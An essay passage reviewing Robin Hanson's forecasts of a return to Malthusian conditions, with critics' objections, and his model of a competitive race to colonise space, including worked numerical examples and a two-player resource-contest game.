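In this account, groups like the Amish and Haredim come to dominate within a few centuries, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire. They then build a new rich, peaceful and uniform world, and their culture drifts in turn. In the 2009 forecast, by contrast, a short age of wealth gives way to a very long age of adaptive behaviour. If every fertile group loses its high fertility once it becomes dominant and rich, population could rise and fall many times without settling near subsistence. The 2009 forecast holds only if some group stays fertile when rich or wealth ends for good.

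Critics have mostly attacked the claim that fewer people will produce less innovation. Ivan, in a follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, calls it the weakest part of the argument, because the history of invention is so patchy that population alone is unlikely to explain it. He quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution. Boyd thinks that specialised institutions have made science less dependent on the number of people, and that extra people bring diminishing returns anyway. He would worry about a population of 100,000, but thinks ten billion is a lot. Hanson replied that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics. That is a poor answer to a claim about institutions, though Jones's models do give a reason to expect fewer ideas from fewer people.

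Machines could also do the inventing. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI would keep the economy growing, but doubts that it will arrive in time. Ivan considers this pessimistic given the 50 to 100 years Hanson allows, and AI's recent progress makes it hard to share Hanson's doubt. But AI would not bring back abundance for workers. Hanson expects human-level AIs, like ems, to earn Malthusian wages, and he thinks they would restore selection between cultures only if they were free to develop their own.

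A more philosophical objection is that if the Amish replace modern liberal culture, selection has worked as it should. The LessWrong post asks why Hanson calls this a problem for humanity, when everything he fears losing is something our own culture values. Hanson agreed that this was the idea, and answered that people who value their culture should want to keep it, just as Romans who liked theirs should have wanted to prevent its fall. He added that the fall of such a global culture would probably be widely destructive. This answer makes the concern reasonable, but it means Hanson can't claim to judge from outside his own culture. It also leaves the tension Ivan noticed, that Hanson wants to protect some modern values from selection but blames the decline on a lack of selection.

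The remedies Hanson considers are unattractive. The world could break up into many small, insular societies, which would greatly reduce innovation, or poverty, war and disease could return. Ivan adds that subsidising new communities would achieve little unless they were insular enough to keep their children, and voters tend to call such communities cults.

### Whether anyone could stop it

The freedom premise could fail even if fertile groups exist and keep their children as members. But an authority that wanted to stop them would have to be thorough and patient. If it missed one community of 1,000 people that doubled every 25 years, that community would grow to 8 billion in less than 600 years.

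In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, Wei Dai listed a world government with a population policy as the first way to avoid Hanson's conclusion. The second was defence strong enough for nations, or even families, to keep out invaders and immigrants, so that they could limit their own numbers and stay rich. Hanson agreed that this might keep the median income high inside those nations, but said it would not keep the world's median high. Dai answered that it could if something else led most nations to limit births. Without strong defence, he thought, nearly every nation would have to agree to do so, which is much less likely.

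Dai's third escape was that competition itself could reward population control, because a country that spends too much on raising children and too little on machines may fall behind its rivals. Dai believed this was why China had adopted its one-child policy. Hanson told him to learn more growth theory but didn't say what the error was. Another commenter guessed that Hanson meant the owners of machines would spend the proceeds on reproduction. But Dai was asking what a government might stop families from doing in order to stay powerful, not what they would do if left alone. His idea deserved a better answer, especially if machines that nobody counts as people can do most of the work.

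Dai also suggested that a meme, an idea that spreads from mind to mind, could keep population down by persuading people to spend their time promoting it instead of raising children. Hanson replied that the same argument would apply to any use of resources that doesn't promote the meme, and asked why having children couldn't be a good way to spread one. The Amish way of life, for example, attracts almost no converts but spreads because parents pass it on to their many children.

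Finally, wars, plagues or other disasters might recur often enough to hold population down. Hanson did not respond to this possibility in the discussion. It is consistent with Malthusian theory, in which a higher death rate allows survivors a higher income. But as another commenter noted, much of the population would still fail to survive, which is the part of the theory people most dislike.

Dai argued that someone who calls an outcome inevitable should check whether every way of avoiding it is improbable, including ways nobody has thought of. He did not claim that any of these five escapes was likely, but if they were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 41 percent. Hanson was offering a best estimate, which is consistent with that much doubt.

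Other commenters argued over whether population control could last. One predicted that people would evolve to overcome any obstacle to reproduction, so if contraception separated sex from reproduction, they would come to want babies more directly. Another compared society to the human body, where cells could multiply until they ran short of resources, but most stop in response to signals and the immune system destroys most of the rest. A society that added new controls faster than people evolved to evade them might contain population growth indefinitely. However, cancer shows that such controls sometimes fail, and the body's controls only have to last a lifetime.

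In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi treats the question as one about coordination in general. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well fed and more diseased than foragers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming.

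Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence could prevent such a future. A defensive advantage protected foragers in the Andaman Islands, because farmers could not reach them until ships improved. He uses the fishers of Alanya in Turkey as an example of coordination without a ruler. They agreed to limit licences and rotate fishing spots, and policed the system themselves. Agreements between states are harder because no one can force a state to keep its word, though deposits held by a third party or better ways of verifying promises might help.

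If competition is bound to decide the outcome when all three safeguards are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance, assuming the ones before it have failed, must give that future at least one chance in eight. Lowering this minimum below 1 percent would take about 80 percent confidence in each safeguard. The actual chance could be higher, because a world government might exist but decline to restrict births, or it might collapse. Assadi notes that even a million years of world government would be a small part of the time that Earth can support life, although it would cover all of Hanson's horizon.

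He cites Hanson's 2009 essay as one reason to think that today's freedom from competition may not last. Another is that rapid changes in technology keep changing which practices win, so none has time to spread everywhere; if technology stopped changing, the winning practices could take over. But those practices wouldn't have to involve large families, and an evolutionary future wouldn't have to be poor. A society could outcompete its rivals through better weapons or machines while keeping its population small.

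Assadi also thinks artificial general intelligence could make it easier for people to choose their future. AI systems don't have to age or die, and their owners could restore an earlier copy if a system's goals began to drift. A society that relied on them to enforce its rules might therefore keep the same values indefinitely. But people could also copy and modify digital minds for economic advantage, and if no one controlled that competition, these minds could evolve much faster than any human group.

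## Competition for resources in space

A government that limited births on Earth could still lose control of people who left. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), published eleven years before the dreamtime essay, Hanson worked out how such people would behave after many generations of spreading between the stars. The cosmic commons is the unclaimed matter and energy in space, which goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson thinks he can predict what the colonists do without knowing what they enjoy, because those at the outer edge of settlement will descend from those who moved outward fastest.

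### The race at the leading edge

In the model, colonists send probes called seeds to resource-rich places called oases, such as star systems. A seed that lands safely grows into a colony, which eventually launches seeds of its own. Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that everyone has the same technology and it has stopped improving, and that colonists vary enough for some to try each workable strategy. He also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before landing there, and that oases are alike and evenly spread.

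| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| x | distance a seed flies | 30 light-years |
| v | speed of a seed in flight | half light speed |
| s | time a colony grows before launching | 272 years |
| T | time from one landing to the next, s + x/v | 332 years |
| R | resources available for seeds after time s | 20 |
| C | cost of one seed | 1 |
| A | seeds launched for each one that survives the flight | 20 |
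| G | seeds that arrive per colony on average, R/(C·A) | 1 |

A line of colonies advances at an average speed of x/T. The leading edge belongs to the line with the highest x/T among those with G of at least 1, since a line with a lower G dies out. If G is above 1, colonists have seeds to spare, so some can launch a little earlier or aim a little farther. Fewer of their seeds survive, but the survivors pull ahead, and their descendants become the new leading edge. This continues until G falls to 1, when an average of one seed per oasis survives to found another colony, however many the oasis sends out.

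Hanson doesn't specify growth or death rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that each seed takes 1 unit of resources to make, and that a colony has s³ units s centuries after landing. It can then send one seed after 100 years, 8 after 200 or 27 after 300. If deaths in flight average one per 10 light-years, a colony must send A = e^(x/10) seeds for an average of one to survive a hop of x light-years. Setting s³ equal to A gives x = 30 ln s. Flight takes the same time per light-year whatever the length of the hop, so the fastest line spends the least time growing per light-year gained. It therefore minimizes s/ln s, which is smallest when s = e, or about 2.72 centuries.

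| Years of growth before launch | Seeds sent | Length of hop (light-years) | Years per generation | Speed of advance (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.4 | 12 | 174 | 0.070 |
| 200 | 8 | 21 | 242 | 0.086 |
| 272 | 20 | 30 | 332 | 0.090 |
| 400 | 64 | 42 | 483 | 0.086 |
| 600 | 216 | 54 | 708 | 0.076 |

Colonists who launch after 200 years are only 5 percent slower than the fastest. But after 10,000 years they are 43 light-years behind, which is more than one hop, and their rivals have had first pick of every oasis in between.

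Making seeds fly at almost the speed of light instead of half would speed up the advance only from 0.09 to 0.10 of light speed, because colonies spend most of their time growing. Making seeds tougher would help much more, because halving the death rate in flight reduces the number needed for one survivor to its square root. The colony in the example would then need between four and five seeds instead of 20. In Hanson's larger example, a million seeds that are twice as tough do as well as a trillion ordinary ones.

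Life at the leading edge resembles subsistence because deaths in flight cancel out all the growth at the oases, and colonists who spend much on anything but growing and launching fall behind. The model also connects this race to Hanson's premise about growth. If the death rate per light-year is constant, the fastest colonists launch only once growth at their oasis has begun to slow. Hanson therefore suggests that colonists with these preferences would not leave our solar system in earnest until its economy had slowed too.

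### What the wave leaves behind

Hanson compares the wave of colonists to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling, meaning whatever supports fast growth, and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Collecting most of a star's light might take too long to return the resources invested in it, so colonists in a hurry would leave the star alone.

Most colonists gradually fall behind, through bad luck or because other seeds have already taken the oases they aimed for. They stay longer at each oasis and send out more seeds, which usually fly more slowly. But Hanson assumes that they keep their ancestors' preferences, so they keep trying to reach the front instead of settling down. The last few oases stay empty because free ones become too hard to find. If a colony can make at most 1,000 seeds, then even if none die in flight, each needs at least a one in 1,000 chance of finding a free oasis,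 or the colony will on average fail to replace itself.

A wave of aliens could therefore have passed our solar system and left it untouched in a large, quiet region. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby stars like the sun, which found that local matter intercepts less than 1 percent of each star's light. That would be puzzling if advanced civilisations had settled most stars and stayed. Hanson predicts that astronomers would find other traces of a wave: a distant "wall" of new colonies, a shortage of the resources that support the fastest growth, abandoned mines and launchers, and the remains of seeds that died on the way. Hanson says he calculated in later work on alien civilisations how large the borders of their territory might look in the sky.

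None of this is evidence that the wave happened. As Hanson says, the sky isn't puzzling if star systems almost never produce a civilisation that spreads. He also acknowledges that the model doesn't account for a second, slower wave, which could follow the first and use what it left. If the second wave moved at 79 percent of the first one's speed, it would cover about half as much volume as the first.

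### Colonists who stay

Hanson's 2008 book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* applies the model to our descendants a million years from now. "Hardscrapple" refers to a life without luxuries. Hanson gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 percent of those descendants, a much weaker claim than the best estimate he offered a year later in the dreamtime essay. He adds that he is neither praising this future nor warning against it.

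According to the chapter, colonists could escape control once growth and invention near Earth slow. Until then, later expeditions would be richer and better equipped, and could overrun anyone who had left without permission. Afterward, colonists far enough ahead could ignore threats from behind, and Hanson writes that "the competition genie would be out of the bottle." A world government would therefore have to establish its rules before growth slows, and make sure that colonists and their descendants kept them.

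The chapter also changes the picture of the region behind the front. When a colony sends out nearly everything it has, a few residents might keep a little equipment and give up the race. This barely slows the seeds that have left, so competition selects against it only weakly. The residents can then develop their own oasis and settle the empty ones nearby. Hanson says that even rare cases like this would turn this region from "dead and empty to lively and full". If a settled oasis is easy to defend, the first people to stay can keep newcomers out indefinitely.

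Hanson concludes that the way of life in such regions could be somewhat arbitrary for a long time. This weakens the link between the race and universal poverty, because the 1998 paper says that most of the colonised volume will eventually lie far behind the front. The race would determine whose descendants live there, but not what they want or how they live. They might still become poor through ordinary population growth, unless they limited births, as Wei Dai suggested well-defended nations could do.

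### Whether patient colonists could keep up

Colonists who want happy lives could also choose this course from the start. They could race as hard as anyone until they had claimed all they could reach, and only then start using it for themselves. Their seeds would need some extra instructions, but a seed that can build an industrial economy from raw materials already carries a huge amount of information. If the extra instructions slowed the advance by one part in a trillion, these colonists would arrive between five and six days late after travelling 15 billion light-years at close to light speed.

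A delay that small would matter in an endless race, but the race must end because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the farthest reachable galaxies at a present distance of about 15 billion light-years. Differences in luck would matter far more than a gap of a few days. Patient colonists would also have no reason to use up the resources they hold once little unclaimed space is left.

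The plan takes foresight and self-control, because the colonists must neither stop too early nor forget why they were racing. People would probably find this very hard over millions of generations, but digital seeds might not. A computer can compare several copies of its instructions and correct errors, so its goals could survive copying far better than a biological species' instincts do. Someone could still launch seeds with different goals, but if patient seeds can spread almost as fast as impatient ones, the impatient ones would have little advantage.

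A more basic objection is that there may be too few generations for selection between strategies, which needs many rounds of landing and launching. Hanson's colonists go through many rounds because they make short hops, but Sandberg points out that probes sent straight to distant galaxies would go through few. In the invented example above, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide would take more than 3,000 hops. If deaths in flight averaged one per 10,000 light-years instead of one per 10, the best hop would be 30,000 light-years, and a line of colonies could cross the galaxy in four hops.

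Much therefore depends on how dangerous the journey is, which nobody knows yet. Sandberg calculates that if dust grains are large enough to destroy probes, the number of probes needed for one to survive rises exponentially with distance. Losses hardly matter up to a certain distance but soon make longer journeys impractical. The 2008 chapter simply assumes that no seed can travel a million light-years quickly and reliably in one flight.

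### How much a race would burn

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* does not estimate what share of space's resources the colonists would use. They could take everything that supports rapid growth and still use only a tiny fraction of the energy stored in a galaxy's stars.

Sandberg comes closer to an estimate. Suppose a civilisation turns a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. With perfect conversion, their speed as a fraction of light speed is √(1 − f²). If half the mass goes into probes, they travel at 87 percent of light speed. If a tenth does, they reach 99.5 percent. Cutting the share from a tenth to a hundredth reduces the number of probes by nine-tenths and increases their speed by about half a percent. In practice, probes also need fuel to stop, and dust and radiation do more damage to faster ones.

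Sandberg calculates that, on these assumptions, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send about 5 × 10^14 kilograms of probes to each of the 10^15 stars in a supercluster, a large group of galaxies, at about 96 percent of light speed. He concludes that travelling at high speed would use very few resources compared with those the colonists could reach.

Sandberg also finds that the richer of two otherwise equal groups wins, because it can put more energy into sending the same probes to the same places. It can still lose through bad strategy. In one example, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources immediately launches for a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival would take 361 years to fly there directly, but arrives after 214 by first gathering resources from nearby stars. As in Hanson's model, stopping to grow before a long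 flight helps, though here the colonists need only a modest volume of nearby space.

Sandberg notes that even once everyone's probes fly as fast as possible, a group might use more resources to launch huge numbers of them as "lottery tickets", hoping that one gets there first. Rivals could also send warships. One toy game that people use in this debate illustrates how many resources such a contest could consume.

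Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each spends some amount c of its half, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to spending. Player A therefore ends up with

(0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B).

A increases its spending until an extra unit wins only one more unit of the second galaxy, which happens when c_B/(c_A + c_B)² = 1. The players are in the same position, so they spend the same amount c, and the condition becomes 1/(4c) = 1. Each spends 0.25, wins half of the second galaxy and ends up with 0.75. If they had agreed to split it, each would have had 1, so the contest destroys half a galaxy out of two.

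The players in this game would find it hard to keep their spending low without an enforceable agreement. If both players spend only 0.01, each ends up with 0.99. But if A then raises its spending to 0.09, it wins nine-tenths of the second galaxy and ends up with 1.31, while B falls to 0.59.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that extra spending always wins extra territory. If spending beyond 0.01 had no effect, because more speed or more probes would no longer help, both players would spend 0.01 and lose almost nothing. Sandberg's figures make this plausible for a contest of speed, but they don't show whether it would hold in a contest of numbers or a war.

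### Property rights and bargains

Property rights could remove the reason to race by settling everyone's share of space before anyone left. Hanson (1998) doubted this would work. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, an email to Wei Dai that March about an earlier version of the paper, he argued that effective rights would slow colonisation, so anyone who broke them could get ahead, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In the invented example, reaching colonists 60 light-years ahead in a single flight would take about 400 seeds for each one that arrived, compared with 20 if the colonists were 30 light-years ahead.

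Dai suggested that others could treat the offenders' descendants as outlaws and attack them wherever they went. Hanson replied that every seed would then need to prove its ancestry, and that outlaws who stayed ahead of the law-abiding colonists might not care. Dai also thought that colonists with a common ancestry might respect each other's claims across a large region. Hanson agreed this might help, but said colonists in each region would still fear falling behind their neighbours.

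Dai (1998) answered that this pressure would apply only along the borders between regions. Each region would concentrate its resources there, and the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that they would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out. Dai's suggestion is worth modelling because most of a large region lies far from its borders. Hanson had also admitted in the earlier email that if property rights were enforceable, behaviour would depend on what colonists value, which he did not know how to predict, so his forecast of life at the frontier holds only if those rights fail.

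Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, distinguishes two problems that a race could create. In the first, everyone would prefer to go slower but nobody trusts the others to do so, as in the two-galaxy game. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this problem because all sides want an agreement and better technology may help them make credible promises.

The second problem is colonists who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Carlsmith calls their values "locust-like". They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner, and nobody could persuade them to stop by offering a better use for it, because they want to burn it. A patient rival could copy their strategy only by burning the resources it hoped to enjoy. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the energy calculations. If reaching near-maximum speed takes little energy,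 these colonists gain little from their wastefulness, but if each extra bit of speed or military strength keeps giving an advantage, they could win most of the available resources.

Carlsmith suggests such a world might not be worthless, since its inhabitants would have to be clever enough to build spaceships and might well be conscious. He still thinks the best futures would require preventing these values from arising or gaining much power. But that could mean restricting who may settle space, reproduce or build weapons, and he worries that a government with this much control could become tyrannical or stop all further learning.

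How much control is necessary depends partly on whether defence beats attack. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can repel invaders using far fewer resources than an invasion takes, though he allows that long-range weapons might destroy it with little effort. Sandberg adds that defenders could burn their own resources so that an invader couldn't take them. This would deter an invader who wanted the resources, but not one who only wanted to eliminate a rival. Large structures around a star might also be easy targets, because they cannot dodge. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence would win. If they are wrong, colonists who stopped racing and stayed behind would still have to compete, by putting much of their resources into weapons.
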